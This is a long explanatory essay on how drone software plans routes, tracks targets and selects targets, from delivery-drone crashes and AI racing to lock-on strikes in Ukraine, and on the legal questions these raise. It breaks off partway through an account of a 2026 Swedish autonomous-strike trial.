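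Suppose a delivery drone has to cross 3 kilometres of countryside, mapped in squares 100 metres wide. Its software picks the route with the lowest total penalty, and the developers have given each square of open field a penalty of 1 and each square of school playground a penalty of 50. The straight route crosses 27 squares of field and 3 of playground, for a total of 177. A detour around the school crosses 36 squares of field, for a total of 36, so the drone takes the detour. If the developers had set the playground penalty at 2, the straight route would have totalled 33, and the drone would have flown over the playground. After an accident, the penalty they chose would be evidence of how seriously they took the risk. Military planners weigh other dangers. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukraine's ministry uses software before launch to choose routes less exposed to Russian air defences and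 jamming.

A common search method scores each partial route by adding the distance, flight time or energy used so far to an estimate of how much more is needed to reach the destination. It extends the route with the lowest score first and stops when no unfinished route could beat the best complete one. If the estimates are never too high, the method is certain to find the best route on the map by the chosen measure. That route may still run straight through a new crane that the map doesn't show.

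The drone therefore keeps a second, smaller map made from its own sensors, such as cameras or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software marks the space around the drone as free, occupied or unknown and recalculates the next few seconds of flight many times a minute, or many times a second on a fast drone. Developers have to decide whether the software should treat unknown space as free or occupied. The drone may round a corner into a wall if the software treats that space as free, or hover in front of a hedge until the battery runs low if it treats the space as occupied.

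Some developers leave out the maps and train a neural network to turn camera images directly into flight commands. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the network earns points for progress, loses them for crashes, and gradually learns to produce commands that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning, and the trained network is called a policy. A policy can react fast, but it leaves no cost map or planned route for an investigator to examine.

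Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) note in *MonoRace* that policies that turn images directly into commands had not yet matched the best racing systems. Their own racing drone, built at Delft University of Technology, is a compromise that combines two neural networks with a filter. One network picks out the race gates in the image, the filter estimates the drone's position from them, and a second, very small network turns that estimate into motor commands 500 times a second. An investigator could at least check whether the estimated position was right.

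### Stopping in time

Even good obstacle detection helps only if the drone has room to react:

Stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², the drone travels 3 metres before it starts to brake and 22.5 metres while braking, 25.5 metres in all. If its sensors first detect a wire at 20 metres, it hits the wire at about 7 m/s. Flying at 13 m/s would prevent the collision, because the stopping distance falls to 19.5 metres. A faster computer would not be enough at 15 m/s, since braking alone takes more than 20 metres.

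The drone could also climb over the wire. Rising 2 metres at the same acceleration would take about 16 metres of forward flight, including the delay, so this would work if the software judged the wire's height correctly and nothing hung above the wire.

Wires are hard to see. The camera used in the earlier calculations, with its 9-millimetre lens, would show a wire one centimetre thick as 1.5 pixels wide at 20 metres and a third of a pixel wide at 100 metres. In November 2025, an Amazon delivery drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, while climbing away from a customer's garden, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The drone damaged its propellers but landed itself, and nobody was hurt.

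### Racing against people

Drone racing is a good measure of flying skill because software and human champions can fly the same course against the clock. At the first academic competition, in 2016, the top speed was 0.6 m/s, slower than walking pace. In 2022, Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, beat champion pilots with peak speeds of around 22 m/s (the results were published in 2023). It raced on a controlled indoor track, and its developers had trained part of its software with an external motion-tracking system.

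The Delft drone won without that help in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. It reached 100 km/h and beat three human world champions in successive knockout rounds. The course had 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide, in a hall 100 metres long. The organisers allowed each drone a single forward-facing colour camera and inertial sensors (*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing*, 2025). DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, calls the victory the first by an AI-controlled drone over a human pilot in an international racing competition.

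The drone's best official time in the knockout was 16.59 seconds for two laps, while the fastest human time in the results was 19.14 seconds. But none of its three human opponents has a recorded time in the heat they lost, and neither drone has one in the final. The software was clearly faster, but the knockout provides little evidence of how reliably it finished.

Bahnam and colleagues trained several versions of the control network and found that the more aggressive ones were faster and the more conservative ones safer. Their most reliable version succeeded in 38 of 43 flights (88.4%), and most of the mishaps came from development work or hardware. In simulation, every version succeeded about 90% of the time. The simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates poorly, because it did not properly reproduce real-flight errors in the camera-based position estimate. A manufacturer who offers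 a simulated crash rate as proof of safety should have to explain how the simulator handled those errors.

The next season, a human won. In January 2026 the South Korean pilot MinChan Kim beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute by five heats to four, after the drone clipped a gate in the last heat and could not recover, according to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. The same team set the championship's fastest autonomous lap, 12.032 seconds, according to Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI*. One of its researchers, Aaesha Al Shehhi, said that unfamiliar lighting can affect a drone's camera and that another drone nearby can disturb its sensors enough that it loses control. In a race between four autonomous drones, only one completed the course.

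Other traffic was also a problem in 2025, when the Delft drone came third in its four-drone race because it had no way to avoid collisions. *On Your Own* (2025) lists racing several drones safely and estimating position reliably at extreme speed as open research questions.

Racing software usually has a map of the gates, but a delivery drone flying over a changing suburb has no equivalent map. In 2026 the AI Grand Prix, a contest founded by the American defence company Anduril, removed part of that advantage by keeping the exact gate positions secret. Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, describes a semi-final drone that flew into the frame of the first gate at full speed. A Czech team programmed its drone to find one gate, pass through it carefully and only then look for the next. The team came ninth of fifteen and reached the final.

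### Amazon's crashes in Oregon and Arizona

Crashes in ordinary service tend to have more mundane causes than racing crashes. On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones, which take off, fly and land without a pilot, crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first had dropped a package at a dummy house and was coming in to land when it cut the power to its propellers 66 metres up. Four minutes later, the second cut its propeller power at about 56 metres.

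Amazon's drones crashed after wrong lidar readings led their software to conclude that they were already on the ground, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American air accidents, named a false altitude indication from a recent software update as the probable cause, according to the record copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

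It is uncertain what disrupted the lidar, but Bloomberg's and FLYING's accounts both involve the software update. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the update had made the sensors more susceptible to interference from rain. According to FLYING, however, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

The previous model also had two switches underneath that closed when it touched the ground. One of Bloomberg's sources said its software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Under that rule, a single false lidar reading in flight could not have stopped the motors, because both switches would still have been open. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. It called the reporting misleading and said it had found ways to replicate the switches. It later said it used several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading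 could not cause a crash.

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same stationary crane nine minutes apart in Tolleson, Arizona, near Phoenix. The times below come from the NTSB's factual narratives in NTSB Reports (2025) and *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at the building site |
| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area and finds no obstruction |
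| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits it |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits it |

Amazon's crews normally scanned twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so a crane raised after the morning scan could go unrecorded for hours. The planned route was about 200 feet (61 metres) above the ground. The crane's operator put the crane's height at about 197 feet and estimated that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 feet. According to its data, the second drone dropped from 200 feet to 60 in its last four seconds, but it may have been falling after the collision.

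FLYING reports that the MK30 is supposed to make an emergency landing when it meets an unexpected obstacle. The narratives do not explain why the drones' own sensors failed to keep them clear. They also omit what Amazon's staff knew when the second drone took off, about seven minutes after the first stopped sending data. That knowledge would matter a good deal to any claim for damages.

In both states, the second drone repeated the first one's accident within minutes. Identical drones share software, maps and blind spots, so they can repeat each other's mistakes in a way that human pilots usually don't. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, an American lobby group for pilots, argued that the crane collisions pointed to a systemic problem. The day after the collisions, Amazon announced that flights would resume the following day, Friday, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone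 Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025).

Nobody was hurt in these crashes. At a light show in Orlando in December 2024, however, several drones lost control and one struck a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*.

### What the operator knows at launch

A person who sends out a delivery drone knows the address, planned height, permitted area and battery reserve, and may have seen a planned route. The software may still change the drone's path in response to a crane, a gust or another aircraft. In an emergency, an MK30 chooses its own clear landing spot, so its operator cannot know in advance whose property it will land on.

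The limits depend on navigation. Software enforces a boundary by comparing it with the drone's estimated position, so if a soldier draws the edge of a search area 300 metres from a village and the estimate is off by 200 metres, the drone may come within 100 metres of the houses while its log shows it inside the line. The soldier can't know the exact error at launch, but can check beforehand how long the flight is, how old the stored images are and whether there is snow on the ground, each of which affects how large the error is likely to be.

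## Following a target that a person has chosen

A soldier flying a drone over a video link can lose the picture seconds before the drone reaches its target, such as a lorry. With lock-on, the soldier marks the target while it is still visible, and software follows it from then on, even if the link fails. The function was first developed for civilian use. According to CSIS, Skydio first developed its tracking for consumer drones in 2014, and its early uses included following athletes.

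### Predicting, matching and updating

When a person marks an object, the software stores a small picture of it and its position in the frame. It then repeats three steps, perhaps ten times a second on a small onboard computer.

The software first predicts where the object will appear in the next frame, usually by assuming that it keeps moving at the same speed. If a lorry is 400 pixels from the left edge of the frame and moves 5 pixels to the right between frames, its predicted position is 405. When the drone turns, the whole scene shifts in the frame, and the software measures that shift from the movement of the background. If the scene shifts 20 pixels to the left, the predicted position becomes 385.

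Next, the software compares the stored picture with patches of the new frame around 385 and scores how well each one matches. Searching only nearby saves computation and rules out similar lorries elsewhere in the frame. If the best match is at 388, the software places the lorry between 385 and 388, corrects its estimate of the lorry's speed and repeats the process.

Many trackers also refresh the stored picture, because a lorry looks different from behind than from the side. But if a branch covers half the lorry when the tracker refreshes the picture, the new picture will include the branch. To limit this risk, the tracking system in *Architecture and evaluation protocol for transformer-based visual object tracking in UAV applications* (Borne, Notin and colleagues, 2026) refreshes the picture only when its confidence is above a threshold.

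A tracker of this kind does not need to identify the object it follows, so if the soldier has mistaken a civilian lorry for a military one, the software will keep following that lorry until the strike.

### Losing the target or switching to another

When a bridge hides the lorry, the software has no image to match and must predict where the lorry will be. If the lorry enters a 45-metre underpass at 15 metres per second, the software expects it to come out after three seconds. If the lorry stops inside and a similar one comes out at that moment, the wrong lorry fits both the predicted position and the stored picture. The software may then update its stored picture from the new lorry, which makes it less likely to return to the original.

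Drones are especially prone to such switches. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) points out that vehicles seen from the air are small, look alike, stand close together and often pass behind bridges, trees and buildings. In *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking*, a study of general video, Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič (2025) found that trackers often switch permanently to a look-alike when the target leaves the frame and comes back. They gave an existing tracker a memory of earlier frames in which it had told the target and the look-alike apart. On 180 videos chosen for their look-alikes, this raised the share of frames tracked successfully from 88.7% to 94.4%, halving the failures.

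Borne and colleagues measured how much of a drone video passes before a tracker completely loses its target for the first time. They added moving shapes that occasionally hid the target, and simulated the delays of an onboard computer. The table gives averages for two trackers, OSTrack and MixFormerV2, with and without a module that predicts motion and corrects for camera movement.

| Difficulty in the video | OSTrack alone | OSTrack with prediction | MixFormerV2 alone | MixFormerV2 with prediction |
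|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target hidden for a time | 43% | 50% | 37% | 51% |
| Similar objects nearby | 61% | 65% | 51% | 61% |
| Fast movement | 16% | 24% | 15% | 25% |

The gains from prediction largely vanished on a real onboard computer, where both trackers lasted about half the video with or without it. Processing speed mattered more, since the trackers without prediction lasted 69% to 73% of the way through the same videos when they could process every frame with no delay. A buyer therefore needs to know which computer produced a quoted tracking figure. These percentages are not the odds of a failed strike, because a test video differs from a drone's final approach in length and view.

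### Why lock-on spread in Ukraine

The radio link between the operator and the drone tends to fail near the target. Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS, so the video can break up just as the drone arrives. Hills and buildings also block the signal. Even a working link may lag by two or three seconds, and a drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 50 to 75 metres in that time.

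Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment and a former drone operator, says that a satellite link can drop during a sharp manoeuvre or a steep dive. He told Business Insider that a large share of modern Ukrainian drones can finish a strike after losing the link, but that the operator still picks the target, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). Kateryna Stepanenko, a researcher at the Institute for the Study of War, describes Russian practice in much the same way in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

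Drones can also resist jamming without more autonomy. Some trail a fibre-optic cable, so there is no radio signal to jam and the operator can see and steer all the way to the target. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these drones now make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. A commander may therefore be able to choose between a drone that an operator can still call off and one that nobody can reach.

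### Adoption and hit rates

Ukraine's defence ministry says that more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision are in use against enemy targets, and that more than 200 companies make AI-enabled drones. The ministry buys and promotes these systems and wants all frontline drones to have such software. Its count is of types of system and includes some that navigate or recognise objects, so it gives little indication of how many strikes used lock-on. CSIS reports that in 2024, before the ministry's count, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built or ordered that year.

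The best-known claim about results is also from CSIS, which says that autonomous navigation makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed. CSIS counts the final approach to a target that an operator has confirmed as autonomous navigation. The claim is based on the rise from 10–20% to 70–80% mentioned earlier. Several military and company interviewees agreed on those figures, but CSIS does not give the number of missions. The figures also do not fit the claim very well, because a rise from 20% to 70% is three and a half times, while one from 10% to 80% is eight times.

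How much lock-on helps also depends on the pilot's skill. Frontline operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots succeed on 30% to 50% of missions without it, so a rate of 70% to 80% would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as high. Lock-on probably helps novices most, which fits a claim from BFBS Forces News, repeated in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026), that it makes inexperienced operators up to four times more effective. This may be the same estimate at second hand, and the Ukrainian outlet that published it has an interest in Ukraine's success.

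Soldiers have been less impressed with this software than manufacturers. Drone makers told CSIS that one widely used system can hit targets moving at up to 80 km/h. But in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025), a pilot named Bohdan says the software his unit tested handled moving targets badly, such as a vehicle on rough ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit, found that it made errors around trees and could misidentify a shiny puddle as a vehicle. He found it most useful when the target was already burning and easy to see.

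Poor products explain some of this. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the drone software company Twist Robotics, says Ukrainian units first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024 but had largely lost interest by June, after another company sold them cheap kits without training. Sakharchuk competes with such sellers, but his account explains how one soldier could call lock-on useless while another relied on it.

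The software has had more than a year to improve since Bohdan and Volkov spoke, and adoption has grown. Small targets are still difficult, though. A National Guard programmer who goes by "Jack" told Euromaidan Press in 2026 that small targets need good cameras, which are expensive, especially thermal ones.

### The time between lock and strike

Lock-on separates the moment of choice from the moment of impact, and the length of the gap is easy to estimate:

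Time gap = distance at lock ÷ speed of the drone

The next table assumes a drone flying at 25 metres per second towards a parked lorry, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second and a car driving at 50 km/h.

| Distance at lock | Time gap | Distance the pedestrian covers | Distance the car covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 12 seconds | 17 m | 167 m |
| 1 km | 40 seconds | 56 m | 556 m |
| 2 km | 80 seconds | 112 m | 1.1 km |

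In 12 seconds, a pedestrian can walk from a doorway to the side of the lorry. In 40 seconds, a car that was out of sight when the drone locked on can pull up beside it, or the lorry's driver can climb out and a child can climb in. The time between lock and strike is longer if the target is driving away. If the lorry moves off at 10 metres per second, the drone closes the distance at only 15 metres per second, so it takes 67 seconds to strike after locking on from 1 kilometre away.

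A longer range lets the operator choose the target before jamming begins. But the operator must judge a smaller, less detailed image, and the situation has more time to change after the choice.

The time between lock-on and impact matters most when the operator cannot watch the drone's approach. A drone might take 40 seconds to reach a lorry that its operator locked on to from 1 kilometre away. If jamming cuts the video link 250 metres from the lorry, the operator can watch the first 30 seconds but not the last 10. If the link fails just after lock-on, the operator sees almost none of the approach. After a strike, investigators would want to know both when the operator locked on and when the picture disappeared.

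### Calling off an attack

The law of war requires attackers to call off a strike they have already decided on, where feasible, once they can see that it would be unlawful. The ICRC holds that they must also keep gathering information during the attack as far as feasible, and that instructions given in advance are not enough by themselves.

While the link works, this duty applies to lock-on much as it does to remote piloting. The operator has to keep watching after locking on, and the drone needs a way to accept a cancellation. CSIS describes a system that lets the pilot make small corrections after lock-on if the link survives. A lawyer would want to know whether the pilot could also have turned the drone away from a civilian bus.

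Once the link is gone, nobody can send a command or see the picture that would reveal a mistake. An operator could fairly argue that the law requires only what is feasible, and that nothing was feasible by then. But the operator had already chosen when to lock on, and a commander had chosen which drone to send. If the commander expected jamming over a busy street and had a fibre-optic drone available, the commander should have to explain why the unit did not use it.

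Developers also decide in advance what a drone does when it loses its target. It might, for example, break off the attack or continue towards the target's last predicted position. Breaking off could spare people nobody had seen. The ICRC says that technical features such as self-deactivation do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions when using autonomous weapons, and the same reasoning seems to apply to lock-on.

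States disagree about how much human control over attacks the law should require. The JURIST commentary *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) favours direct control at all times over the less strict standard of being able to cancel, suspend or modify attacks. A drone that has locked on to its target and has no link to its operator meets neither standard in its last seconds of flight, even though it falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

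The bombing of a railway bridge in Serbia was an early test of how investigators treat civilians who arrive after a weapon has been launched. On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at the bridge over the Grdelica gorge, and a passenger train came onto it while the bomb was in flight. The crew then launched another bomb at the far end of the bridge and hit parts of the train again. At least ten people died. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said that the pilot saw the train less than a second before the first bomb hit and could not divert it because it was locked on.

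A committee reviewed the bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It considered the argument, made in a technical report, that the crew had more time than that. The committee thought that even on the report's estimate, the person controlling the bomb probably had less than seven or eight seconds. It found that the bridge was a lawful target and did not see enough basis to investigate the first strike. Its members disagreed about whether the second strike showed an element of recklessness, but agreed not to recommend an investigation.

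Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* is more critical, arguing that an aircraft could have flown over the area beforehand to check for trains, and that continuing the attack after hitting one suggested the mission was to destroy the bridge regardless of harm to civilians.

The committee's reasoning also applies to drones, although the committee only gave advice and was not a court. An operator who had a working picture for 30 seconds can't use the excuse of having had only seven or eight. If the screen went dark, the operator has a better excuse for the first strike, but a much weaker one for sending another drone to the same place without looking again.

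### When the drone hits something else

There is a good argument that lock-on does not change who is responsible for a strike. A person saw a particular lorry, judged it to be military, considered who was nearby and decided to strike. The software only carried out that decision, as a missile's guidance system would. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes lock-on for a similar reason.

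The argument works best if the person really made the choice. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes military target selection as a process that narrows a pool of candidates in stages. For example, an intelligence officer may have named the road, a commander may have approved attacks on lorries there, and recognition software may have drawn a box around one of them before the operator pressed a button. Responsibility was already spread among several people before lock-on existed. If the operator merely accepted the software's suggestion, the software played a larger part in the choice than the term "lock-on" implies.

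The argument still holds if a civilian arrives after the drone locks on, because the operator chose the lorry and a court can ask whether the operator should have expected people to come near it in the next 12 or 40 seconds.

Legal responsibility is much harder to assign when the drone switches targets. If it follows an army lorry into an underpass and then mistakenly follows a bread van out, it is tracking a vehicle that nobody chose. The stored picture was supposed to identify one lorry, but after the interruption it worked more like a target profile, which any similar vehicle could match. The operator's decision to attack the lorry may have been lawful. Any fault would then have to lie in locking on when similar vehicles were nearby and the road was about to disappear from view, or in fielding software that people knew was prone to switching targets.

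It may also be difficult to prove that the drone switched targets. If the link failed before the underpass, the last picture the operator received shows the army lorry, correctly marked. The frames that would show the switch were on the drone, and the strike may have destroyed them.

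## Letting the drone choose its target, alone or in a group

In lock-on, the operator chooses a particular lorry, so a drone that follows a bread van out of an underpass instead has switched to the wrong target. In a category search, the operator gives the drone only a description of the target and some limits. If the software mistakes the bread van for an army lorry, the drone can strike it without departing from its instructions.

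### What people set and what software settles

Before the search starts, people set an area, usually by drawing a boundary on a map, and a time limit. They also set the target profile and the confidence threshold. Different people may make these choices. A soldier might draw the boundary on the morning of the launch, while a developer might have chosen the threshold a year earlier and never learned where the drone would fly.

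The software decides everything else during the flight. It compares each object the sensors detect with the profile and ignores any that score below the threshold or lie outside the boundary. The drone attacks an object that meets both conditions, so the software determines which object is attacked, when, and from which direction, which can matter a good deal if there is a house on one side of the road. If nothing qualifies before the time runs out, the drone does what its developers programmed for that case, such as landing or flying home.

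The method is older than modern machine learning. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch, according to the Ukrainian news site Internetua in *Без втручання людей* (2026). Its target profile is a radar signal, and far fewer objects emit one than look like a lorry from the air.

When several objects match, the software must also choose among them. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), a Swedish software company's account of its own trial, describes a program that ranks every detected vehicle and sends the drone towards the one with the highest score. If a higher-ranked vehicle comes into view, the drone can change course without operator input. People decide beforehand what counts towards the score, much as the developers of a delivery drone decide how strongly it should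 avoid playgrounds. Unless they also give weight to bystanders, a radar vehicle parked beside a clinic could outrank an ordinary lorry in an empty field.

When a vehicle drops out of view, Scaleout's software also stores the vehicle's last position, steers the drone there and looks for it again. If the drone then selected a similar vehicle instead, that would be an error in lock-on. But any vehicle of the same type fits the instructions in a category search, so a log might not show that anything had gone wrong.

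### How the length of a search changes the risk

Suppose a drone searches a road that 100 civilian lorries use every hour, and its software wrongly matches 0.5% of them to the profile "military lorry". The army lorries it was sent to find left the day before. The chance of at least one wrong match is then:

Chance of a wrong match = 1 − 0.995ⁿ, where n is the number of civilian lorries examined

| Length of search | Civilian lorries examined | Chance of at least one wrong match |
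|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 10 | 5% |
| 30 minutes | 50 | 22% |
| 1 hour | 100 | 39% |
| 2 hours | 200 | 63% |

The same drone with the same software is about eight times as likely to hit a civilian lorry in an hour of searching as in six minutes. Doubling the length of road it searches would raise the risk about as much as doubling the time. The formula simplifies by treating every lorry as a separate chance of error. If the software errs only on one model of lorry, the risk depends on how many lorries of that model use the road.

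If the drone found an army lorry on the road early, the risk to civilians would fall, because the strike would end the search. But when Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces tried target-finding software at the front, it often missed Russian tanks and other targets that pilots could see, one of their officers told Euromaidan Press. A drone that misses a tank keeps searching, and every further minute may bring more civilian vehicles past its camera.

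The officer expected the software to improve with time. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, expected the next version of its model to match the best drone pilots. He said the current version identified Russian targets with more than 80% certainty, and showed Euromaidan Press pictures of vehicles with a percentage above each one. Those percentages appear to be confidence scores rather than measured accuracy.

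### Dividing the work among several drones

Armies have a practical reason to want group search. "Walrus", a mathematician who develops drones for Ukraine's National Guard, told Euromaidan Press that one operator could control strikes on several targets at once if the weapons were autonomous, which would help an army short of people.

The simplest way to divide the work is to give each drone its own sector before launch. Each drone then searches for a category of target without needing contact with the others. Alternatively, a computer can assign tasks during the mission. TechSpot describes a test that the company Scout AI ran in California. After someone entered a command phrase, a large AI model planned the mission and delegated parts of it to smaller models on a ground vehicle and a drone. The system found its target and destroyed it with an explosive drone.

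Drones can also divide tasks among themselves by exchanging messages. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the Ukrainian army is deploying small groups of drones that decide which one attacks first and when. Their software comes from Swarmer, an American company.

Choosing which drone attacks first is a much smaller decision than choosing what to attack. In a test in Florida, one soldier used Auterion's software to direct several drones against three targets. According to Auterion's account in Autonomy Global, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, while the software steered the drones, held their formation and kept them from getting in each other's way. A person had decided what to strike, so the drones were not searching for targets as a group. Companies and journalists use "swarm" for both arrangements, so an investigator would have to find out whether people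 gave the group particular targets or only a description.

### Why a group is harder to predict

Suppose two rescue drones have detected two warm spots, one at the edge of a wood and one beside a barn. Drone A is 500 metres from the wood and 600 from the barn, and drone B is 510 metres from the wood and 900 from the barn. The software pairs the closest drone and spot first, then sends the other drone to the other spot. Drone A goes to the wood, and drone B flies to the barn at 15 metres per second, arriving after 60 seconds.

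If a gust pushes drone A 20 metres further from the wood, drone B becomes the closest and goes there instead, and drone A reaches the barn after 40 seconds. Nothing has malfunctioned, but a gust that hit one drone has changed what both do and brought one arrival forward by 20 seconds. In a strike on a road, 20 seconds could determine whether a bus is passing the target.

Engineers call a group's behaviour emergent when it arises from interactions among its members and no single member's rules describe it. Anyone could work out the result in this example by hand, but with ten drones that all move, detect new objects and respond to one another's choices, each small change can set off others.

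The number of possible results also grows very quickly as drones are added. One drone choosing among 15 objects has 15 possible results. Ten drones that each choose a different object can end up with any of 3,003 sets of ten objects, and there are nearly 11 billion ways to assign the drones to them. Testers can fly only a tiny fraction of these, so they have to rely on simulation. The simulator for the Delft racing drone predicted lap times well but crash rates badly, and a simulator for a group also has to model radio failures and the other drones correctly.

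When radio links fail, drones in a group may act on different information. In Scaleout's design, each drone keeps a record of detections and copies it to the others whenever a radio link allows. If a hill or a jammer breaks the link, the records may differ until the drones are back in contact. Two drones may then both list the same target as free, and both may strike it. The second might arrive as people run to help the wounded. Scaleout describes dividing search areas among several drones as its next step, so double strikes are a foreseeable weakness of such designs and did not happen in its trial.

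Sharing information also changes the pattern of errors. Suppose each of six drones has a 5% chance of striking the wrong object. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one drone errs is 26%, but the chance that all six do is almost zero. If all six act on one shared record, the chance of any error falls to 5%, but an error makes all six strike the wrong object. The average number of wrong strikes is 0.3 in both cases, so a commander who knows only the average can't tell whether to expect occasional errors by single drones or rarer errors by all six at once.

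The recognition software may change between missions. In federated learning, units train the model on what their own drones have recorded and share only the resulting changes, which a computer combines into a new model for everyone. Scaleout offers this so that a battalion that meets unfamiliar camouflage can improve detection for all the others. Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes the promised result as a model that adapts from desert to city within one day of operations. But a battalion that mislabels farm lorries could also spread that error to the others, and a test from last month would be little evidence of how today's model performs. According to Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, the company's platform records every version, which would at least let investigators find out which one a drone was running.

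People can still limit what a group of drones does. They can set a boundary for every drone and cap the total number of strikes, and both limits apply however the drones divide the work. A commander who assigns six drones to six separate sectors loses some efficiency but can predict much better where each drone will be.

### Five reported cases

Public accounts describe five cases in which drones chose their own targets or may have done so. The cases differ a good deal in which decisions people left to the software, and even more in the quality of the evidence.

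| Case | What people fixed | What software chose, according to the accounts | Who could watch or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Possibly the target; disputed | Disputed |
| Near Bakhmut, Ukraine, mid-2024 | A zone near the front line; ten drones | Which targets in the zone to strike | Nobody after launch |
| Karlskoga, Sweden, January 2026 | The mission, its limits and the start | Which vehicle to strike | A standby pilot with a working link |
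| Crimea, reported July 2026 | Not reported | The target | Not reported |
| Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, 6 July 2026 | A particular petrol station; kinds of object to attack there | The object at the station, such as a propane tank | Nobody, since the drone had no antenna |

These cases were far from normal practice. Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers, drone makers, military insiders and analysts before the Zaporizhzhia strike, and concluded that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. One interviewee, Walrus, said instead that both sides already had the capability but weren't using it widely. The accounts from Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia fit Walrus's description better.

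### Libya, 2020

In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Libya described fighting there the year before. The panel wrote that forces of the Tripoli government had used combat drones, or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, to hunt down retreating troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons were programmed so they could attack without a data connection to an operator.

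The panel did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while choosing its own target, although some news outlets took the passage as a record of the first such deaths. The word "or" in the passage leaves open which kind of weapon did the hunting. The manufacturer, STM, has said that an operator has to select the target. A Kargu-2 might have flown under a person's control or in lock-on, and outsiders can't tell which without a flight log. The passage is therefore weak evidence that such a weapon picked out a person in Libya, though it is good evidence that the panel believed these weapons had reached the country.

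### Near Bakhmut, 2024

The account of the Bakhmut test comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads a Ukrainian drone manufacturer. He described the test at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy in London, and New Scientist published the story on 10 June 2026. In *Autonomous Lethal Drones*, Sari, a professor of international law, examines that story.

In Kokhanovskyy's account, ten quadcopters flew by themselves towards the front line in mid-2024. Once they were inside a defined zone, an AI model on each drone searched for targets, identified them and attacked. The drones had no data link and sent back no video, and no Ukrainian was in the area to observe. Ukrainian forces assessed the damage only when they later reached the area.

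Sari advises caution, because nobody has published independent confirmation and parts of the story are odd. Engineers normally run a test to collect data, but this one apparently produced almost none. Live explosives were also unnecessary for testing whether the drones could navigate and pick targets. Kokhanovskyy's company makes drones, so he may have a commercial reason to present Ukrainian technology as advanced.

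Even if the account is accurate, the test's organisers could see from the damage where the drones struck, but not which people or vehicles the software had examined and passed over, or what scores it had given to those it attacked. They would therefore learn very little about how well the drones chose their targets.

The location also affects how much the software had to decide. Sari notes that long stretches of the front line hold practically no civilians, though it is unclear from the story whether this zone was one of them. If the operators had made sure there were no civilians in the zone, they had already distinguished soldiers from civilians themselves, and the drones had less autonomy than the story suggests. The software would still have had to recognise a soldier who was wounded or surrendering, which is relevant to whether the test was lawful.

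### Karlskoga, Sweden, January 2026

The Swedish trial took place in January 2026, during a three-day event that the defence company BAE Systems Bofors held in Karlskoga. About 20 start-ups and technology companies took part. The trial became widely known through press reports in September. According to Internetua, a small drone running Scaleout's software flew over a snow-covered test range, detected several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. According to Pixel Magazine, a screen showed the vehicle's designation with an identification probability of 89%, and the release was automatic.

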